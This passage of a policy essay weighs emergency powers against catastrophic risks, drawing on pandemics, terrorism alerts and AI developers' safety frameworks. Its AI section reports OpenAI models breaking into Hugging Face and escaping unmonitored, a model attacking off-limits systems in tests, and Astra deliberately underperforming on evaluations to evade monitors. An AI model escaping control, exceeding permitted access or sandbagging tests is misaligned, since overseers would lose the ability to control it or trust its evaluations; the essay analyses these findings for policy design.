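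The 30% chance of permanence is an assumption, but not an extreme one, given that France moved its main emergency powers into ordinary law and the American emergency of 2001 has never ended. The result is sensitive to this figure. After an alarm, the measure averts an expected loss of 1.54 and does immediate harm of 1, which leaves a margin of 0.54 to offset the expected harm of permanence. If a reliable sunset clause reduced the chance of permanence below about 11%, acting would be worthwhile again. People who fear the threat most therefore also have a reason to want strict time limits on emergency powers.

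### Lead time

When a danger doubles at a steady rate, a government that allows for lead time should set its trigger at

2^(−lead time / doubling time)

of the dangerous level. If the danger doubles every four months and the response takes nine, this is 2^(−9/4), or about 21%. A government that waited until the danger was halfway there would have four months left and would finish five months too late.

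A four-month doubling time is realistic for some AI capabilities. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, in terms of how long the tasks take people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute makes similar estimates for hacking tasks in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If danger grew in step with task length, these estimates would imply very different triggers:

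| Estimate | Doubling time | Trigger for a nine-month response |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, as estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 46% |
| Hacking tasks, as estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 27% |
| Software tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 23% |
| Software tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | 12% |

A government that set its trigger at 46% in November 2025 would have expected nine months to respond, but at the rate estimated three months later, it would have had about five months.

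Task length is also only a rough guide to danger, which may jump instead of doubling smoothly. Two models that AISI tested after its February estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted. AISI later built a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger defences and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two Astra models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run. An official tracking only whether models passed this test would have seen results go from complete failure to complete success with no intermediate stage.

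The measurements are also getting harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this for skills used in AI research. One response is to set the trigger lower, but then the government acts on weaker evidence and has more false alarms. Where possible, it is better to shorten the lead time. If preparation cut it from nine months to three, the trigger could rise from 21% to 59% of the dangerous level.

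### The value of waiting for information

A government whose evidence passes the threshold may still do better to wait for a second check. If that check were independent of the first and equally accurate, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms in the example and about 25 of the 495 false ones. A confirmed alarm would mean a 77% chance of a real threat, well above even the 25% threshold.

Leaving aside the risk that emergency powers become permanent, acting at once on all 585 alarms saves 315 overall. Acting only on confirmed alarms misses nine more real threats but avoids 470 needless interventions, so it saves 704 if the delay does no harm.

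Delay often does harm, because the measure may work less well later. In this example, waiting is better only if the measure would still avert at least 26% of the loss, compared with 50% now. If a disease was spreading, a month spent rechecking a pathogen sample could easily push the figure below 26%. The second check must also be independent of the first, which it is not if two agencies rely on the same informant.

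In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), the economist Robert Pindyck distinguishes two kinds of irreversibility in pollution policy. Policy costs that can't be recovered are a reason to wait for more information, while permanent damage from pollution is a reason to act sooner than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would suggest.

In Pindyck's basic model, when a policy's costs can't be recovered and future harm is uncertain, the harm must reach γ/(γ − 1) times the ordinary break-even level before the policy is worth adopting. Here γ is a number above 1 that falls as future harm becomes less predictable. With a discount rate of 4% a year, no trend in the harm from each unit of pollution, and yearly swings in that harm of about 20%, γ is 2, so the harm must be twice the break-even level.

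That result depends on being able to act later. Pollution usually accumulates slowly, so a government that waits a year can still cut emissions. But once a pathogen has escaped or thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model, the government can no longer prevent its release, so waiting has little value for such threats.

Loss of liberty can be irreversible too. Nobody can give a detainee back two years of life, and a permanent surveillance power is an irrecoverable loss of the kind Pindyck describes. When both the harm and the measure are irreversible, a government should look for a reversible step that keeps its options open. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) similarly recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm buy an "option" to prevent it later. An order delaying the release of an AI model for two weeks would be such an option, giving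 officials time for a second check.

However, Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that the lack of information that makes waiting attractive also makes the costs and benefits of waiting hard to calculate.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, the head of the CIA briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on fears that Pakistani scientists were offering to help al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney replied that if there was even a 1% chance of this, the United States had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". This became known as the one percent doctrine.

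Critics say the doctrine has the same weakness as the *Dennis* formula, because under either one a large enough L can justify almost anything. If the loss in the worked example were 20,000 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 0.01%.

The doctrine breaks the rule, though, because it treats a 1% chance as a certainty. If a threat has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 20 units, and a measure would avert half of that loss, the rule justifies the measure if it causes a loss of up to 0.1 units. Treating the threat as certain raises that limit to 10 units, which is 100 times too high.

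Even when the possible loss is enormous, defenders of the rule can answer that extreme measures also do enormous harm. City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios* recounts Sunstein's example of closing America's borders because a cargo ship might carry a nuclear weapon. The closure might itself kill thousands of people by increasing poverty around the world. A government also faces too many remote dangers to treat them all as certain. London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a review of the same Sunstein book, describes soldiers filling Grand Central Station in 2003 as officials pursued supposed hidden messages that came to almost nothing.

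Governments may also neglect catastrophes because they are improbable. Richard Posner, then a federal judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that governments spent too little on small chances of human extinction. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives two reasons to expect such neglect: people sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of catastrophe matters, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now but bring benefits much later. A one-in-a-million danger can justify a telescope that looks for asteroids, because the telescope is cheap and takes away nobody's freedom.

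These replies do not fully answer the objection. If the loss is human extinction, p × e × L may exceed the cost of almost any measure even when p is tiny. But nobody can reliably tell a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an unprecedented disaster from a one-in-a-million chance, and the difference changes the result a hundredfold. It is therefore reasonable to require a minimum level of evidence for severe measures, however large the possible loss.

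### When the probability is disputed

Even much larger probabilities can be little more than guesses. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it in 1921 from risks with known odds.

Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that the distinction between risk and uncertainty was valid, because people's choices can be treated as if they rested on numerical probabilities. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' reactions to cars and strange noises also imply probabilities. Being able to infer a probability from someone's behaviour does not make it a sound basis for policy.

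A government often needs only a range of probabilities to decide. A measure with a 10% threshold passes if experts agree that the threat's probability is between 12% and 40%, and fails if they agree that it is between 1% and 8%. Experts need to settle their disagreement only when the threshold falls inside their range, as a 25% threshold would in the first case. A minister who rejects a measure with a 10% threshold but accepts the other figures is implicitly judging the threat to be less than 10% likely, and can be asked to defend that judgment.

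If even a range of probabilities can't be estimated, one alternative is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein discusses, imagines choosing between an option that gives you either $100 or a bullet and one that gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks wiser. Following John Rawls, Gardiner would use maximin only when there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the chooser cares little about the potential gains the safer option gives up. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

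These conditions may hold for a duty to report dangerous experiments, which requires little sacrifice, but they do not hold for a ban on advanced AI, which Sunstein expects would eliminate the worst cases but also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Maximin gives no clear answer when a measure has a terrible worst case of its own, such as a permanent police state.

In *Beyond Cheneyism and Snowdenism* (2016), Sunstein argues that supporters of surveillance take precautions against loss of life while opponents take precautions against loss of privacy, and that each approach draws attention to only some of the risks.

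### Rights that should not be traded

Many lawyers and philosophers would object to including liberty in C at all. Suppose each of the 585 alarms in the example concerned a different person, and the government detained them all. It would lock up 495 innocent people to stop 90 dangerous ones, and the rule would support this at the 10% threshold.

Criminal courts require a much higher probability. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. American free-speech law also rejects simply weighing costs against benefits, as Sunstein notes in *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?* (2016).

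One reply is to use the formula only to choose among measures that the law permits. This would rule out torture however large L is, as human-rights treaties already require. For rights that a state may limit, someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and a government that refuses to estimate harms and benefits will make the same trade-off without showing its reasoning.

Estimates can be biased, however. Posner applied cost-benefit reasoning to constitutional rights in *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006), and critics complained that guesses had led him to approve nearly everything the Bush administration did. A total also doesn't show who bears the costs. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* defends cost-benefit analysis but adds that governments should consider how fairly costs and benefits are shared. Lord Bingham objected to the Belmarsh detentions partly because their burden was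 shared unfairly.

A fixed minimum probability for detention would answer much of the objection. If the minimum were Blackstone's 91%, an alarm confirmed by a second check, at 77%, would not be enough, but a third independent confirmation would raise the probability to 98% and justify detention. Under such a rule, the government would sometimes release a dangerous person, as criminal courts already do. With an engineered pathogen, one such release could be a catastrophe, so the government would do better to secure the pathogen and the laboratory first, which it could do on weaker evidence than it would need to imprison the staff.

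## How triggers written in advance have worked

Officials can use a threshold probability only if they can tell when a threat has reached it, and nobody can observe a probability directly. Triggers are therefore based on something easier to establish. Some are based on a measured number, such as the computing power used to train a model. Others are based on an event, such as a case of smallpox, or on the decision of named experts. Governments have tried all three kinds against disease and terrorism, and AI companies have been writing their own triggers since 2023.

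### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, tell national health officials when they must report an outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO). Under Annex 2, they must always report four diseases: smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For other outbreaks they answer four questions:

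1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The questions cover diseases that nobody has thought to list. COVID-19 was not on any list in December 2019, but a cluster of unexplained pneumonia was plainly serious and unexpected.

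The weakness is that the country reporting an outbreak also suffers the travel and trade restrictions in the fourth question. WHO staff learned of the Wuhan cluster on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the local health authority's website. They asked China about it the next day and received details on 3 January.

After a notification, the WHO's director-general consults a committee of outside experts and decides whether to declare an emergency. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through international spread and potentially need a coordinated response. Directors-general declared eight such emergencies between 2007 and 2024. Once an emergency is declared, the WHO can issue recommendations but cannot compel any government to follow them.

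### Late for Ebola and for COVID-19

Guinea confirmed an Ebola outbreak in March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the epidemic was out of control. The WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, when countries had reported about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000 people.

Emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 showed that senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried that the affected countries would see it as a hostile act. An independent panel that reviewed the response called the delay unjustifiable. The worry had some basis, since dozens of countries later imposed travel restrictions against WHO advice, making it harder to get aid workers in. But the officials were supposed to judge whether the outbreak met the criteria, and the likely reaction of governments had influenced their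 judgment.

The World Health Organization's expert committee on COVID-19 was divided when it first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, so the director-general waited until 30 January to declare an emergency. In the week between, confirmed cases worldwide rose from 581 to 7,818, partly because testing was catching up. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the first meeting.

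It is doubtful how much that week mattered. The panel also called February 2020 a "lost month", because many governments did little even after the declaration. They reacted more strongly on 11 March, when the director-general used the word "pandemic", which had no legal meaning in the Regulations. An earlier alarm would have helped only those governments that were prepared to act on it. (The powers they then used, and what happened to democratic checks, come up in a later section.)

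In June 2024 the WHO's member states adopted amendments that legally define a "pandemic emergency". It is a declared emergency caused by a communicable disease that is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely across several countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require a faster and broader international response. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. The United States rejected them, and it left the WHO in January 2026.

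The words "high risk" allow the director-general to act before hospitals fill up. However, the new level sits above the one that was twice declared late. The reviewers of the Ebola response had wanted a lower level, so that the WHO could raise a partial alarm without declaring a full emergency. Negotiators considered such an "early action alert" but dropped it.

### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In early 1976 a new influenza virus, similar to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The virus never spread beyond the base, but about 45 million people had been vaccinated by 16 December, when the government stopped the campaign because some of them were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis.

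Investigators found a little over 500 people who had developed the syndrome after vaccination, of whom about 30 died. Some would have fallen ill anyway. According to later estimates, the vaccine caused just under one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in total.

This was a false alarm, but the original decision is easier to defend than its reputation suggests. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who wrote the official post-mortem in 1978, found that the experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans. If a vaccine would have prevented half the deaths in a repeat, even a 2% chance implies an average of 6,750 lives saved. Antibiotics would have made a repeat less deadly, but that average would have to fall a long way to reach 30.

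The government's mistake was to decide in March both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone. Albert Sabin, the developer of the oral polio vaccine, came to favour stockpiling the doses until the virus reappeared. By October, when vaccinations began, the southern hemisphere had gone a whole winter without an outbreak, so a pandemic was presumably much less likely than in March. The government had a trigger for starting the campaign, but it had no trigger for stopping it and no rule requiring anyone to reassess the odds.

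### Colour-coded terrorism alerts

In March 2002 the Bush administration introduced a scale of five threat levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Officials were to ask how credible and well corroborated the information was, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how grave the consequences would be. These sensible questions resemble the tests for a clear and imminent threat, but no rule linked particular answers to particular colours, and the public could not see the evidence.

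Officials raised the whole country from yellow to orange five times, all before the end of 2003. Three later increases covered only particular targets, such as financial buildings or public transport. The level reached red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain, after police uncovered the liquid-explosives plot. The levels then stayed the same for more than four years. The national level never fell to blue or green.

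An official who lowered the alert level would have been blamed for any attack that followed, while other people paid for keeping it high. In 2003 American mayors estimated that an orange alert cost their cities $70 million a week. Alerts may also have helped President Bush, as the sociologist Robb Willer found in 2004 that his approval rating rose by almost three points after government terror warnings. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, later wrote that colleagues had pressed unsuccessfully for a higher level just before the 2004 election and that he had wondered whether their reasons were political.

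The Department of Homeland Security dropped its colour-coded threat levels in April 2011, after a review found that the public had become indifferent to them. The replacement had two levels, "elevated" and "imminent", and every alert had to describe the threat and carry an end date. Under these stricter rules, the department had issued no alerts by December 2015, when it added a lower tier of "bulletins" for threats too vague to qualify for an alert.

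### What happened when AI models reached the thresholds

AI developers' thresholds describe the abilities a model would need to have before the company added safeguards or stopped work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the goal. The company would then "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders may reject its advice.

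When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts told Nolan (2026) that the models seemed to have met the Critical definition. OpenAI would not say whether it agreed. Tyler Johnson, who runs a watchdog group, thought a plain reading supported the experts, but conceded that the definition's phrase "all severity levels" left room to argue that the flaws the models used were not severe enough.

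OpenAI had also underestimated what the model that escaped could do, so its monitoring was not running on that model, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A policy that matches safeguards to expected capability gives little protection when the expectation is too low.

OpenAI was quicker with its next model, Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing any internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training, a hold on the largest planned training run, and a plan to revise the framework. The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra*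 (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, and OpenAI released it to the public two days later.

The threshold was supposed to halt development, but it delayed parts of it for a few weeks. OpenAI can fairly reply that the framework required a halt only until adequate safeguards were specified, and that it had built them. Its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack off-limits systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. The threshold therefore changed what the company did. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided when its own safeguards were good enough, and each week of delay cost it money.

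Anthropic's record shows a different problem, which is that a company that sets its own safeguards can also narrow them. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In May 2025 it activated stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that a new model had reached the threshold for them. That same month, in what it called a minor revision, it narrowed the accompanying security standard to leave out sophisticated insiders.

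In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Competition was another reason, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if rivals were "blazing ahead".

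METR's policy director warned that without a fixed line, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic still says it is free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that is much weaker than a promise to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years. Some revisions improved the policy, for example by defining more clearly what counts as doubling the pace of AI progress. Still, such frequent changes make it very hard for outsiders to hold a company to its commitments.

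### California's reporting law and a proposal for China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this voluntary system into law. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish their own thresholds and follow their own frameworks. All developers covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

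The shorter deadline sounds like an early warning, but the definition of an incident limits it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
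- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Three of the four triggers require that harm has already happened. Legislators narrowed the list this way to meet objections from the bill's opponents. If a thief copied a dangerous model's weights but had not yet used them, the theft would not have to be reported. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably count only if breaking out of a test environment is a form of deception. Annex 2 of the health regulations is better designed in this respect, because it requires a country to report an outbreak that might spread even if it has not yet killed anyone.

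*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes building developers' thresholds into China's four-stage emergency planning. Developers would set the thresholds and plan safeguards during the prevention stage, then test models against the thresholds during the monitoring stage. Regulators already require companies to register public AI services, and could refuse registration to any company without a frontier safety policy. A voluntary Chinese framework from 2025 already has "yellow lines" for more caution and "red lines" that can stop development or release.

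This would give thresholds legal force, which they lack when a company can rewrite them on its own. The proposal acknowledges that it works only for dangers that someone has anticipated and can measure. It also contains little about the last two stages, response and recovery, when a government would need emergency powers.

### Numbers, lists and judgement compared

| Design | Examples | How it typically fails |
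|---|---|---|
| Measured number | SB 53's computing threshold; scores on AI tests | Gaming: people, or the model, keep the number low while the danger grows |
| List of events | SB 53's four incidents; the diseases countries must always report | Surprise: the danger is not on the list, or appears there too late |
| Expert judgement | WHO declarations; colour-coded alerts | Political pressure: the experts or their superiors consider who will be angry |

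Numerical triggers are quick to check and hard to dispute, which makes them attractive in a crisis. But they measure the danger only indirectly, and can become less accurate over time. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about a ninth of that in two years, and would fall outside the California law without any deliberate evasion. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the definition every year, though the legislature would still have to adopt them.

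A model may also manipulate its own test scores. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. There is no sign that it does this unprompted, but a trigger based on scores is reliable only if the model is trying its best. Scores also stop being informative at the top of the scale. Astra got 100% on one hacking test, and OpenAI had to build a new one because the model might have seen the answers in training.

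Lists of specific events work better than general questions when an event is easy to recognise and always matters. A single case of smallpox anywhere would be an emergency, and no committee needs to discuss it. For a technology with little history, a list mostly covers the accidents its drafters could imagine. General questions like those in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations help in that case, but someone has to answer them honestly.

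Experts can deal with surprises, but the cases above suggest that their errors depend on whom the decision would hurt. The WHO was late to declare an Ebola emergency, which would have hurt the governments whose cooperation it needed. Officials kept the terrorism level high, which protected them from blame while cities paid for the extra security. An AI company that declared its own model too dangerous would pay for the delay itself, so it would probably be slow to do so. A government that wanted to punish a company or favour a rival would have an incentive to declare quickly.

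Disagreement over whether a model has crossed a threshold can also delay a response. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers set different thresholds and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm a crossing. One remedy, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both used, is to act when experts cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. This means fewer missed crossings but more false alarms, so it suits extra monitoring much better than a long shutdown.

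The same reasoning favours using different triggers for different measures. Crossing a computing threshold could require a developer to test its model, since a false alarm would take up only some staff time. A theft of weights or an escape from a test environment could require a report within a day, even if no one had been hurt. Suspending a model would need the judgement of experts who work for neither the company nor the minister, and who would have to publish as much of their reasoning as they safely could. The experience of 1976 suggests that the suspension order should also name a date on which the experts must review the evidence.

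## Which civil liberties may be limited, and by how much

A review date limits how long a suspension can last, but it does not show that the government was entitled to order one. Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places decide such questions with a proportionality test. Britain's Supreme Court set out a widely used version in 2013, in a case about Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from Britain's financial sector to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The test has four steps:

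1. Legitimate aim: is the goal important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Suitability: does the measure help to achieve the goal?
3. Necessity: would a less intrusive measure work about as well?
4. Balance: does the benefit outweigh the harm to the people affected?

A measure has to pass all four parts of the proportionality test. Bank Mellat won because a narrow majority of the judges saw no good reason to single it out when other Iranian banks posed much the same risk. An AI company could make the same complaint if a government suspended its model but left a rival's equally capable model on sale.

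### A suspended model and a monitored public

Officials might suspend a new AI model for 30 days while experts check evidence that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Or they might continuously monitor everyone able to order synthetic DNA, including their purchases, messages and laboratory work. Both measures aim to prevent an engineered epidemic, so both easily pass the first step.

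Whether a measure is suitable depends on technical details. The suspension works if the model runs only on the company's servers, but does little if people have already downloaded it. The monitoring could catch someone who buys DNA openly, but might miss someone who steals it from a colleague's freezer.

The company might argue that a full suspension is unnecessary because it could block questions about biology and leave the rest of the model running. That would be less intrusive, but if testers could easily get around the block, the government could justify a full suspension. The government would still have to explain why the suspension needed to last 30 days if the check took only ten.

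A more obvious alternative to the monitoring is to check DNA orders instead of people. Many suppliers already compare orders with the genes of dangerous organisms, but the checks are imperfect. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign the genes for known toxins so that screening software often missed them, and that updated software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. The natural first response is to improve the software and make every supplier use it. Monitoring scientists' messages would probably fail the third step unless this had been tried and had not worked.

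If it did reach the fourth step, the result would be closer than critics of surveillance might expect. Suppose 500,000 people can order synthetic DNA and five of them are each planning an attack. A system that flagged 90% of plotters and one in a thousand of everyone else would flag about 500 innocent people and four or five plotters. Investigating 500 people to prevent several massacres could well be worth it. But officials would also be reading the messages of half a million people for as long as the threat lasted, which is the larger harm. If there were no plotters, officials would still read all those messages and flag about 500 innocent people, without preventing any attacks.

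Under the suspension, the company loses a month's sales of one product and its users go without that product for a month, but officials can reverse the suspension in a day. Fairly modest evidence would be enough for it to pass the fourth step.

### The dispute over balancing liberty and security

The fourth step is controversial because it treats liberty and security as things a government can weigh against each other. Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *Terror in the Balance*, defend doing so. They argue that governments should have wide latitude in emergencies to use any legal measure that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. (This is the law professor Eric Posner, a son of Richard Posner, the judge who wrote about catastrophes.)

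The trade-off thesis is easiest to see on a graph with liberty on one axis and security on the other. A curve, called the frontier, joins the best combinations that a government could achieve. Vermeule (2014) explains in *Security and Liberty* that a policy below the frontier can be changed to improve both liberty and security. Once a policy is on the frontier, the government can increase one only by reducing the other.

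Posner and Vermeule also hold that governments balance security and liberty about as well in emergencies as at other times. Many civil libertarians believe that fear makes officials overreact, which is known as the panic thesis. Posner and Vermeule reply that fear can also help people focus, and that judges are no calmer than ministers and know less about the threat. Christianity Today's review, *Terror in the Balance*, quotes their conclusion that government is "better than courts at striking the correct balance". Fifteen years after the 2001 attacks, Vermeule (2016) judged in *Trading Liberty for Security* that American law had given up some liberty "for greater gains in security".

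In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (2010), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that this leaves out who loses liberty. He separates trade-offs within one person's life from trade-offs between people. Drivers who must wear seat belts lose a little freedom and get the extra safety themselves. But when an airline removes Muslim men from a flight because another passenger saw them praying, the men lose their liberty and the other passengers feel safer. Some people lose safety as well. In July 2005, London police hunting for bombers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician.

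The total number of hours of liberty lost does not show how the loss is distributed. Taking one hour from each of a million people adds up to a million hours, as does locking up a hundred people for 10,000 hours each, or about fourteen months. Waldron argues that rights exist to limit what the majority may demand of a few people, so a government that trades them away whenever the total looks favourable does not really treat them as rights.

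Waldron also argues that a loss of liberty does not prove a gain in safety. According to Sagar's *Who Holds the Balance?* (2009), Waldron suggested in an earlier article that after an attack the public wants to see something "striking and unusual" done, whether or not it works. The meaning of security is also unclear. Waldron's *Safety and Security* reports a search of two political philosophy journals that found seventy articles with "liberty" or "freedom" in the title and none with "security". A curfew may increase security if the word means only staying alive, but may reduce it if the word also means being able to rely on one's way of life.

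Vermeule's best answer is that all this is compatible with the trade-off thesis. Some policies are wasteful, he grants, and liberty may be part of security, but at some point more security still requires less liberty, and no critic has proposed a clear alternative. Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance* observes that the balance metaphor keeps "rising out of the ashes of its very rejection". On minorities, Posner and Vermeule reply that majorities can exploit them in ordinary politics too, and that emergencies need not make this worse. The internment of Japanese Americans is hard to reconcile with that reply.

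Vermeule is right about the logic, but the thesis gives officials little guidance, because they cannot use it to determine whether a particular policy is on the frontier. The bulk collection of phone records was probably well below it, since Congress could end the programme with almost no loss of security. Measures that governments adopt in a hurry are especially likely to be wasteful in this way. Officials should therefore have to show that a measure makes people safer before anyone asks how much liberty to give up for it.

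### Rules as protection against mistakes

*In Case of Emergency* (2009) gives a different reason to keep legal limits in a crisis. People under pressure make fatal mistakes, and following set rules helps prevent them. Its author, the law professor Stephen Holmes, watched two nurses prepare a blood transfusion for his daughter, who was in a coma. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other read it from the patient's chart, then they swapped and read both again. They took the time to do this because the situation was urgent.

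Holmes thinks that rules such as habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court review the detention, can protect governments from their own mistakes. Frightened officials fixate on one danger and are slow to admit errors. If they have to justify a detention to an outsider, someone may notice that they are holding the wrong person. Guantánamo supports this argument, since the military often did not know whom it had locked up there.

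Posner and Vermeule warn that in an emergency "procedural excess can be disastrous". Holmes replies that people confuse urgent dangers with new ones. Nurses face the same problems every day, whereas nobody has much experience with an escaped AI system. If a danger is urgent but familiar, responders need fixed steps they have rehearsed. A new danger that will last for years leaves time to consult, so officials need rules about how to decide, like the medical rule of getting a second opinion before major surgery.

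An AI emergency could be both urgent and new, which is the hardest case for Holmes. Even then, a rehearsed second check would usually be worth an hour's delay, because acting wrongly can be dangerous too. Holmes points out that many supposed choices between liberty and security are really choices between two risks. Imprisoning angry young men may keep them off the streets for a while but turn some into committed killers. Similarly, suspending an AI model might stop some attackers but also take it away from engineers who use it to find and repair security flaws.

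Outsiders can check a decision only if they can see the evidence. Sagar imagines a country called Peacestan, whose government announces that neighbouring Warstan is about to invade and that a curfew is necessary. It refuses to publish the intelligence because doing so would expose its sources. Citizens cannot tell whether Warstan is preparing to attack, and the officials who made the claim also decide what evidence to release. Sagar concludes that the public may learn only afterwards what the right balance between security and liberty was. With a dangerous technology, explaining the danger could also spread it, which was Szilard's problem. A judge with security clearance could examine the evidence in private, which would help with the legal questions, but the public would still have to rely on trust.

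### The ticking bomb

Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are not subject to balancing at all. The usual challenge to the absolute ban on torture is a thought experiment in which police have captured a terrorist who has hidden a nuclear bomb in a city. The bomb will explode within hours, and only torture will make him say where it is. Waldron recalls that after 2001 it became routine for philosophers to concede that torture would be right in this case, and then to discuss real prisoners on the assumption that the ban had exceptions.

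The story gives the interrogator knowledge that real interrogators rarely have:

- The bomb exists and works.
- There is still time to find it.
- This prisoner knows where it is.
- Torture will produce the truth in time.
- Nothing else will.

An interrogator who was 90% sure of each point, given the ones before it, would have only a 59% chance of being right about all five. The story also assumes that torture will stay exceptional, but Waldron argues that it spreads through a state's institutions once officials permit it. Holmes thinks the story appeals to supporters of unchecked executive power because it makes such long-term concerns look trivial.

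German police faced something close to the thought experiment in 2002. Magnus Gäfgen had kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt and would not reveal where he was. On the orders of the city's deputy police chief, an officer threatened Gäfgen with severe pain. He soon told them where the boy was, but the boy was already dead. The case is evidence against the claim that coercion never produces the truth, but it also shows that an interrogator can be wrong about whether there is still time. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2010 that the threat was inhuman treatment and that even trying to save a child's life could not justify it.

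The UN Convention against Torture and the main human-rights treaties ban torture even in war or public emergency. Waldron explains that lawmakers made some rights absolute because they expected people to want exceptions when they were frightened or angry. Someone can believe that torture would be morally right in an imagined case and still support a ban without exceptions, because officials would use any exception written for that case when they wrongly believed they were in it.

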